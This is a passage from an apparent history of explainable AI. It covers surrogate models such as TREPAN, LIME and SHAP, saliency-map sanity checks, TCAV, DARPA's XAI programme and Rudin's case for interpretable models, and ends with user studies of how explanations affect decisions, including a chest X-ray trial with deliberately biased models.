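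In step 2, TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of cases reach leaf A, and the tree and the network disagree on 10% of them. Another 10% of cases reach leaf B, and they disagree on half of those. Leaf A scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and leaf B scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN works on leaf B first.

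With limited data, ID3 has fewer cases at each leaf as the tree grows, so the later questions may rest on only two or three examples. TREPAN solves this problem in step 3 by generating new cases, since the network can label as many as TREPAN sends it. The questions with several conditions in step 4 suit networks because a network adds up evidence, while an ordinary tree needs many branches to express "any two of these three".

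A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one is a *surrogate model*. Since TREPAN needs only the network's answers, it can in principle imitate any classifier. (LIME, a well-known method of 2016, fits its surrogate only to the neighbourhood of a single case.)

Craven and Shavlik reported that TREPAN's trees were comprehensible and accurate and agreed closely with the networks. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* describes a test on a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree predicted as well as the network. After such a result there is little reason to keep the network, because the tree can make the predictions and people can read how it reached them. A surrogate is needed as an explanation mainly when it performs worse than the original, and then it must be leaving something out.

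### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is the proportion of cases in which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model it imitates, while accuracy is the proportion in which its answer is right. The two are easy to confuse because a faithful surrogate of an accurate model will score well on both.

Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Three surrogates imitate it.

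| Surrogate | Where it differs from the network | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On 10 questions that the network got right | 90% | 80% |
| B | On the 10 questions that the network got wrong | 90% | 100% |
| C | Nowhere | 100% | 90% |

A and B have the same fidelity, but B is always right and A is wrong in one case out of five. B is the best of the three for answering questions but the worst for finding out what is wrong with the network, because it reproduces none of the network's errors. The reconstructed account of the tetracycline rule had the same drawback, since it gave a sound medical reason and concealed the typing error. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network would be better off with C, which reproduces all ten of the network's mistakes.

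Even perfect fidelity means only that the surrogate and the network give the same answers. If the network that sorts cats from giraffes has learned to rely on the grass, a surrogate that measures necks could agree with it on every photograph in the collection and still give the wrong reason for every answer. The difference would appear only in a test such as a photograph of a giraffe in a car park. Fidelity can therefore be high when faithfulness is low, and a fidelity score means little unless the test includes cases where the possible reasons would lead to different answers.

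### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network predicted best. When comparing a patient who had died with one who had survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who had died in 86% of cases. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors, did so in 77%.

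Other members of the project trained a rule learner on the same records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This would alarm a doctor, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the records was real. Because of this danger, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

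The rule was accurate for patients who received that care, but using it to decide admissions could have killed people. A hospital that sent asthmatics home as low-risk would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. Testing the rule's accuracy on the old records would not have revealed this danger, because the asthmatics in those records had received the treatment.

The neural network had trained on the same data and had very likely learned the same pattern, but nobody could read the pattern in the network. Once the researchers knew about the asthma pattern, they could have corrected for it. They were more worried that the network had learned similar patterns that the rule learner had not found, and they decided it was too risky to use on patients. They preferred logistic regression, although it was less accurate, because they could inspect it.

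Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015, using records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and a type of model that people can read. It calculates the risk as a sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of factors

Here *p* is the probability of death, *b* is a constant, and each *x* is a factor such as age. Each *f* is a curve fitted to the data during training, which a doctor can view as a graph. Logistic regression allows only a straight line for each factor, but these curves can rise, level off or jump. The model predicted deaths at least as well as the less readable methods the group tried.

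The model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern was visible in a graph and anyone could correct it. Suppose a patient's risk without the asthma term is 10%, and the term contributes −0.4. The log-odds fall from −2.2 to −2.6, and the predicted risk falls to about 7%. A doctor can set the term to zero and restore the 10%. This removes the false reassurance but doesn't give the patient's risk without intensive care, which the records could not show because so few asthmatics had gone without it. The group also found that chronic lung disease and a history of heart disease appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason.

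A specialist asked about asthma and pneumonia would have thought about what asthma does to the lungs and given a rule with the opposite conclusion. The learned rule combined the effects of asthma with the effects of the hospitals' response to it, because the training procedure could not separate the two. MYCIN's rules often lacked their reasons too, but unlike the asthma rule, each was something that somebody had believed before it went into the program.

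The pattern "asthma lowers the risk" was also easy to understand, and a reader without medical training might have accepted it as a curious discovery. The doctors caught the problem because they knew that asthma is dangerous and how hospitals treat asthmatics. Stating the pattern in plain words made it possible to check, but checking it required knowledge that the data did not contain.

### Less research, and Bayesian networks

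While researchers were extracting rules from networks, the older work on explaining expert systems was fading. Preece's account of steady progress stops in the early 1990s. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* treats the systems of the 1970s and 1980s as a first generation of explainable AI. In 2004, Lacave and Díez were surprised by how little research there had been on explanation compared with other areas of AI, and described the existing work as isolated. The most likely causes are that companies lost interest in expert systems and that researchers moved to learning methods. Researchers could compare learning methods by accuracy on a shared set of test cases, but they had no equally convenient score for explanations.

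Work continued on Bayesian networks, the belief networks that Heckerman and Shortliffe had recommended in place of certainty factors. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something such as a disease or a test result, arrows connect nodes that directly influence one another, and a table gives the probabilities for each node. Experts can draw the diagram, or a program can learn it from data. Lacave and Díez were building a Bayesian network called Prostanet to diagnose prostate cancer. They wanted it to explain itself, so they reviewed the earlier explanation methods.

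Davis had doubted that a program calculating probabilities could tell a doctor anything useful while it worked. The methods for Bayesian networks partly resolve this doubt. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. A positive test is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which changes the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A symptom twice as common in people with the disease then changes the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%, if the two findings are independent apart from their link to the disease. The program can report that the test multiplied the odds by ten and the symptom by two, which is much more informative than a list of multiplications.

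Lacave and Díez distinguish this close-up view, which follows changes in one variable to its neighbours, from a wider one that traces the main paths from the evidence to the conclusion. They also recommend letting users change a finding to see what the system would have concluded. In work on these networks, "explanation" can also mean the set of diseases that best accounts for a patient's symptoms, which explains the patient's condition rather than the program's reasoning.

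These methods worked because each node in the diagram had a name that a doctor knew. A program that learned a Bayesian network from data usually learned the connections between named nodes that people had chosen beforehand, as Shapiro's experts had chosen the attributes for their chess positions.

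## Deep networks and explanation after the fact, 2012–2022

The methods for explaining Bayesian networks depended on nodes with names. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had about 650,000 nodes, and apart from the 1,000 outputs none of them had a name. Its builders, at the University of Toronto, supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and training produced everything between the pixels and the labels. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the correct label was missing from the entry's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs. The runner-up, which worked from image features that people had designed, missed it for 26.2%. (The winning entry averaged seven networks. One network alone missed it for 18.2%.)

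Until 2012, most vision researchers assumed that someone who understood the task had to design a vision system by hand. The Toronto group recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks, and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers had a point, since a hand-designed system at least recorded what its designers thought mattered in a picture. But the 2012 result made their objection look like a poor reason to reject a method that worked, and within a year or two most of the field had switched to deep networks.

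### What the builders could see

The Toronto group could display the first layer of their network as pictures, because its weights apply directly to pixels. The layer contained detectors for edges at various angles and for blobs of colour. Weights in deeper layers apply to the outputs of other layers, so a picture of them means little. To investigate the last layer before the output, the group took the 4,096 numbers that layer computed for a photograph and searched for other photographs with similar numbers. Such searches returned dogs and elephants in many poses. The network had evidently grouped photographs by their contents, but the searches did not show how.

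Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that there was "no clear understanding" of why such networks performed so well, which left developers to improve them by trial and error. To trace a feature back to the pixels, they set every other value in its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse to produce a picture. Second-layer features responded to corners, third-layer features to textures, and fourth-layer features to things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that it responded to the grass in the background.

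The technique also exposed faults. Like MYCIN's first explanation command, it was a tool for the people building the system. In a network built like the 2012 winner, it showed that the first layer picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and that the second layer contained distortions because the first had sampled the photograph too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus made the detectors 7 pixels across instead of 11 and spaced them 2 pixels apart instead of 4, and the new network classified photographs better.

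They also ran a test that did not require looking inside the network. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's answer became "tennis ball".

### LIME and the neighbourhood of one case

A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that someone applies after the model has given its output. TREPAN's trees were an early example, but a tree that imitates a large network on every possible input is likely to be either inaccurate or too big to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, settled for imitating the model near a single case. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works with any classifier, since it uses only the outputs:

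1. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes thousands of variations by removing random selections of parts, deleting words or greying out patches.
3. It runs the model on every variation and records the output.
4. It gives each variation a weight, which is larger the closer the variation is to the original.
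5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few of the parts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is a variation, and *z*′ is the same variation written as a list with a one for each part present and a zero for each part absent. The weight π(*z*) equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ω penalises complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues used it as a simple limit, such as ten words.

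Suppose a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of coming from a newsgroup on atheism. The figure is 30% without the word "Posting", 80% without the word "moral", and 20% without either. The formula

*g* = 0.2 + 0.6 × (Posting) + 0.1 × (moral)

reproduces all four outputs, so LIME would report "Posting" as the main reason for the answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues found this kind of fault in a real classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the test messages, but it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher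 on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by test score would have led to the wrong choice.

In their best-known experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs of huskies and wolves, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were correct, one was a husky in snow labelled "wolf", and one was a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which left only the most influential patches visible.

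| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also easy to show with patches of the image.

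LIME's explanations here consist of image patches. Its designers chose that unit, and a program drew the boundaries. The students supplied the concept of snow, which they recognised in the patches and knew was irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. Patches cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so removing individual patches would not reveal it.

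### Shapley values and the division of credit

LIME's weights depend on choices its designers made by judgement, such as how quickly a variation's influence falls with distance. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked for a principle that would determine the weights instead. They observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a base value and a contribution from each feature. They then required such explanations to have three properties. The sum must equal the model's actual output. A feature that is absent must contribute nothing. If the model is changed so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its contribution must not fall.

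Only one set of contributions satisfies all three. Game theorists already knew them as Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds. For feature *i* out of *n*, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The factor in front makes the result an average over all possible orders of revealing the features.

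Suppose a model estimates the risk that a patient has an infection, and this patient has a fever and a cough.

| What is known about the patient | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Fever | 30% |
| Cough | 20% |
| Fever and cough | 60% |

With two features there are two orders, so each weight is ½. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. Cough adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second.

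φ(fever) = ½(30 − 10) + ½(60 − 20) = 30

φ(cough) = ½(20 − 10) + ½(60 − 30) = 20

The two values add up to 50 points, the whole rise from 10% to 60%. Separately, the symptoms would have added 20 and 10 points, and the remaining 20 come from having both. The formula splits those 20 points equally, which is fair in a sense, but the patient's doctor can't tell from the two values alone that the combination matters.

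Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, while 30 have more than a billion, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights instead of its original ones. They called the resulting values SHAP.

Deciding how to treat an unknown feature is harder, because most models cannot run with a value missing. Lundberg and Lee define *f*(*S*) as the average prediction over cases that share the known features. Suppose a model relies on fever alone, predicting 60% with a fever and 10% without. Half the patients have a fever, and the same half have a cough. The average prediction is 35%. Learning that a patient has a cough raises it to 60%, because every patient with a cough has a fever. The formula then gives fever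 and cough 12.5 points each, although the model ignores coughs.

To simplify the calculation, Lundberg and Lee suggest treating the features as independent. The program then fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen patients, and in this example fever correctly gets all 25 points. But the model also has to run on patients with a cough and no fever, who do not exist in the data. With hospital records, it might have to estimate the risk for a pregnant man. The model's output for such a patient may be meaningless, but it still goes into the average. The mathematics guarantees a unique answer only after someone has chosen how to handle unknown features.

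SHAP explains a prediction in terms of the model's inputs, which were chosen and named by the people who assembled the data. This suits a table with columns for age, fever and blood pressure, and is why LIME and SHAP are still everyday tools for such data in 2026. If a column is called "risk index 4", knowing how much it contributed tells the reader very little.

### Heat maps and scrambled weights

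For photographs, the most popular explanations were heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour the pixels that matter most to the answer. The simplest kind measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a label. Training uses the same kind of slope, but calculates it for the weights instead of the pixels. These maps were speckled, and later methods cleaned them up. Researchers often judged those methods by whether the results looked sensible.

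Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that explains what the network learned should change greatly during this process. They compared the maps by eye and with several measures of similarity.

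| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Slope of the score for the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back | The map barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the maps from GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation | The map barely changed |
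| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Multiply slopes by the pixel values | The outline remained, but positive and negative areas no longer matched |

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Yet for a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

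The pictures looked plausible because the methods that failed behaved much like edge detectors, which outline the objects in a photograph without using a network. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted naturally assumes that the network recognised the bird. Multiplying by the pixel values has a similar effect on images of handwritten digits. The black background has the value zero, so only the digit can show up, whatever the network has learned.

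*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of earlier randomization tests depended on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a sensible map will highlight that object whether the network's weights are trained or random. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the randomized ones. Its maps therefore partly depend on the network's weights, although the first tests had suggested they did not. But a user with one photograph and one map still cannot tell whether the network was trained or randomized, and the paper acknowledges that nobody knows what the "correct" map would be.

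The checks have held up better than some of the heat maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes them as starting a period of doubt about heat maps, and notes that only two of the methods fully passed. Researchers who propose a new kind of map now have reason to run the checks. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own network in the same way and found that the maps changed considerably. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still mislead.

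Even a good heat map does little more than mark places in a photograph. The viewer has to name what is there and guess how the network used it.

### Concepts as directions in the activations

Been Kim, one of Adebayo's co-authors, worked on a method that starts from the human concept instead. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called it TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It uses the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing one input. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the user proceeds as follows:

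1. Collect photographs of striped things, and another set of random photographs. In one case 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. If the layer has 1,000 nodes, each photograph becomes a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. It finds a flat boundary between them, and the direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept activation vector for "striped".
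4. Take photographs of zebras. For each one, calculate whether moving its activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the score for "zebra".
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

Step 4 multiplies the slope of the zebra score for each node by the matching part of the concept vector, then adds up the results. With two nodes, slopes of 2 and −1 and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so stripes count in favour of "zebra" in that photograph. If the result is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on how often the effect is positive, so many tiny effects can produce a high score.

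Any set of pictures, even a random one, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In two widely used networks, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. So did some concepts the developers would not have wanted, such as "female" for aprons. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents this kind of check as the method's attraction, since one can test whether being a woman affected how strongly a network labelled somebody a doctor.

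To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with a word printed on them, such as "cab" on a picture of a cab. They measured how much each network relied on the word by testing it on photographs without one. TCAV's scores closely followed these results. They then showed 50 people heat maps from the same networks and asked how much the picture and the word had mattered to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

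They also examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease (grade 1), it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often graded mild cases as 2. The eye specialist who saw this wanted the network to give those aneurysms less weight. She could object to how it graded because TCAV had described its behaviour in terms she used.

Of these methods, TCAV comes closest to a translational explanation, since its answers use concepts that people already have. The user chooses a concept and defines it with example pictures, which may not match the meaning of the word. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. The direction labelled "CEO" had apparently captured suits. Hewitt and colleagues worry about the same kind of mismatch in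 the "sentiment neuron". TCAV also tests only the concepts that somebody thinks of, so it could confirm that a network relies on grass to recognise giraffes only if the user already suspected it.

TCAV is now one tool among many, but researchers still widely use its central step of training linear classifiers on activations to look for concepts, including in language models.

### The DARPA programme

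In May 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, started a four-year programme that made "explainable AI", or XAI, the usual name for this field. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system they did not build, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue. The aim was for such people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning and Aha knew that the traces early systems provided had not been enough for users.

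Eleven teams in DARPA's program built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified deep networks to learn features that were easier to explain. Others worked on models that were readable from the start, or on methods like LIME that infer a readable model from a black box's behaviour. DARPA also planned experiments in which people did the same task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, a comparison that few studies of expert systems had made.

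About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through an online marketplace for small jobs. The programme's manager at the end, Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarised the findings:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help.
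- Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging, since the expert-system studies had rarely looked at those cases separately. Physicians had also reported a preference for explanations in 1980, but neither result shows that explanations improved anyone's decisions. In one study, radiologists viewed X-rays along with examples that an algorithm had selected to explain its diagnosis of a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm, but this doesn't show that they had learned to read X-rays better.

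The programme ended without a method that worked everywhere, and one of its teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded that explanations had to be closely tailored to the situation. At a 2025 seminar recorded in *Explainability in Focus*, the researcher Simone Stumpf recalled that the original vision had been to help users without much knowledge of AI trust it appropriately. By then the field had many technical measures of an explanation, such as fidelity and consistency, but researchers described and calculated them differently.

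DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, and illustrated this in its announcement with a graph that put deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Some of its own results did not fit this assumption. A technique called Guided Zoom checked whether a network's evidence for an answer resembled the evidence it used in training, and corrected the answer if not. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

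### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized that graph, pointing out that it was not based on any data and that its axes had no units. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), published in a journal the following year, argued that for decisions about people's health or freedom, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards.

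Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains, because a perfect match would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even when it gives the same output as the model, it may do so for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

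Cynthia Rudin argues that heat maps leave out too much to count as explanations. In her example, one network's maps for two labels of the same photograph, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", look essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers do not notice the similarity.

Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results let her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions much more. For COMPAS, she offers a complete alternative:

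- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from one county in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Because the COMPAS form is so long, a clerk who mistypes 1% of the entries will make at least one error on about 73% of the forms.

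The list looks like an expert system, but a program called CORELS learned it from data. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them, and it found the best one in under a minute.

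COMPAS, by contrast, was designed by experts rather than learned from data. It is a black box only because it is a trade secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. She proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

However, a model can be readable without justifying its predictions. A judge can see that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man, but not why men of that age are arrested so often, or whether the police watch them more closely. As with asthma and pneumonia, someone who knows how the data came about still has to interpret the pattern.

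In 2022 the philosopher John Zerilli gave probably the best reply to Rudin's demand for faithfulness. People explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and aims, without describing what happened in anyone's neurons. These explanations are incomplete, and may not even be realistic as accounts of the brain, but they are the ones people find useful. Zerilli argues that explainable AI is broadly right to put intelligibility before completeness too. His argument supports post hoc explanation where there is no readable alternative, but it gives little reason to prefer a secret program with 130 factors to four lines that do the job as well. The comparison with people is also not entirely reassuring, because experts often could not justify the rules they gave to MYCIN's builders and others.

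Rudin's argument is still strong in 2026 for decisions based on tables of meaningful facts, including many she had in mind. It is much weaker for language models, because nobody has an interpretable model that can do the same work. Rudin acknowledged that interpretability is much harder even to define for images, though she thought developers could build some of it in without losing accuracy.

### Explanation or rationalisation

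A more general objection is that every surrogate rationalises an answer instead of explaining it, much as a person might act from one motive and later offer a more respectable one. Critics say this of LIME because its linear model had no part in producing the network's answer and works in a completely different way. REX had been designed to do something similar, building a separate account of another program's conclusion.

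Will Fleisher, also a philosopher, answered this in 2022 by comparing surrogates to idealised models in science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire, because the attractions hardly matter there. On Fleisher's account, a surrogate can likewise misrepresent how a network computes its answer and still help people understand what the answer depends on. LIME's formula does not accurately describe the husky classifier's arithmetic, but it helped the students notice that the classifier was relying on snow.

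This seems a sound reply to the claim that a surrogate can never explain, but it does not defend every surrogate, because an idealisation must be accurate about whatever the user is asking. A simple model that substitutes race for age and criminal history fails if the question is whether the program uses race. A heat map that stays the same when the network's weights are scrambled is not an idealisation of the network, because it hardly depends on the network.

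Physicists also know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, such as at very high pressure, but someone reading a LIME explanation seldom knows how far from the original case the formula holds. As a partial remedy, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 measuring how well the linear model fits the variations around the case and showing the user that figure with the explanation.

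## What users and courts asked of explanations, 2018–2026

The students who noticed the snow in LIME's pictures only had to judge a classifier. Most users of learned models must make their own decision, with the model's answer as advice. An explanation helps them if it leads them to follow good advice and reject bad advice.

### Explanations and wrong advice

By 2020 several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the models in these experiments were much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the model's help. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by copying all its answers. Anything that made participants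 agree with the model more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive, and others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not win it by copying the model.

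About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases, picked by either LIME or one of the researchers, that supported the answer. No automatic method could explain the logic questions adequately, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones.

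People working alone were right 82% of the time on the beer reviews. They reached 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlighting accompanied the answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure on any of the tasks. They tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. The drop on the logic questions is not very surprising, since a person had written a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, but LIME's highlighting had the same effect on the beer reviews without a human-written argument.

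The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the confidence figure. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and relied on the model less afterwards, which would mean the explanations were safest on reviews that people could already judge without help.

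The researchers also tried a version that included the case for the other answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure model less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. On logic questions, people who doubted the model's answer still had to find the right one. Among those judging beer reviews, 70% found the model's help useful when they saw this version with phrases a researcher had chosen to highlight, compared with 57% of those who saw no explanation. As Dhaliwal had found in 1993, users' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to the users' accuracy.

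These results are hard to reconcile with the summary of DARPA's programme, which reported that explanations helped more when the system was wrong. The effect probably varies with the task and with what the user already knows. Clinicians know much more about medicine than people recruited online know about logic questions, so they might be expected to catch more of a model's mistakes.

### Biased advice about chest X-rays

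The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the university tested the idea in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

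The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model, and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

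Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes two biased models. One gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. The other linked excess weight with heart failure and highlighted body fat.

| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
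| None | 73.0% | |
| Reasonably accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points. The heat maps recovered only about two of those points, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a larger benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

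Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians trained to look for this kind of fault might have used the heat maps better. The participants also worked from written cases and could not examine a patient or ask a colleague.

### What a heat map leaves the doctor to work out

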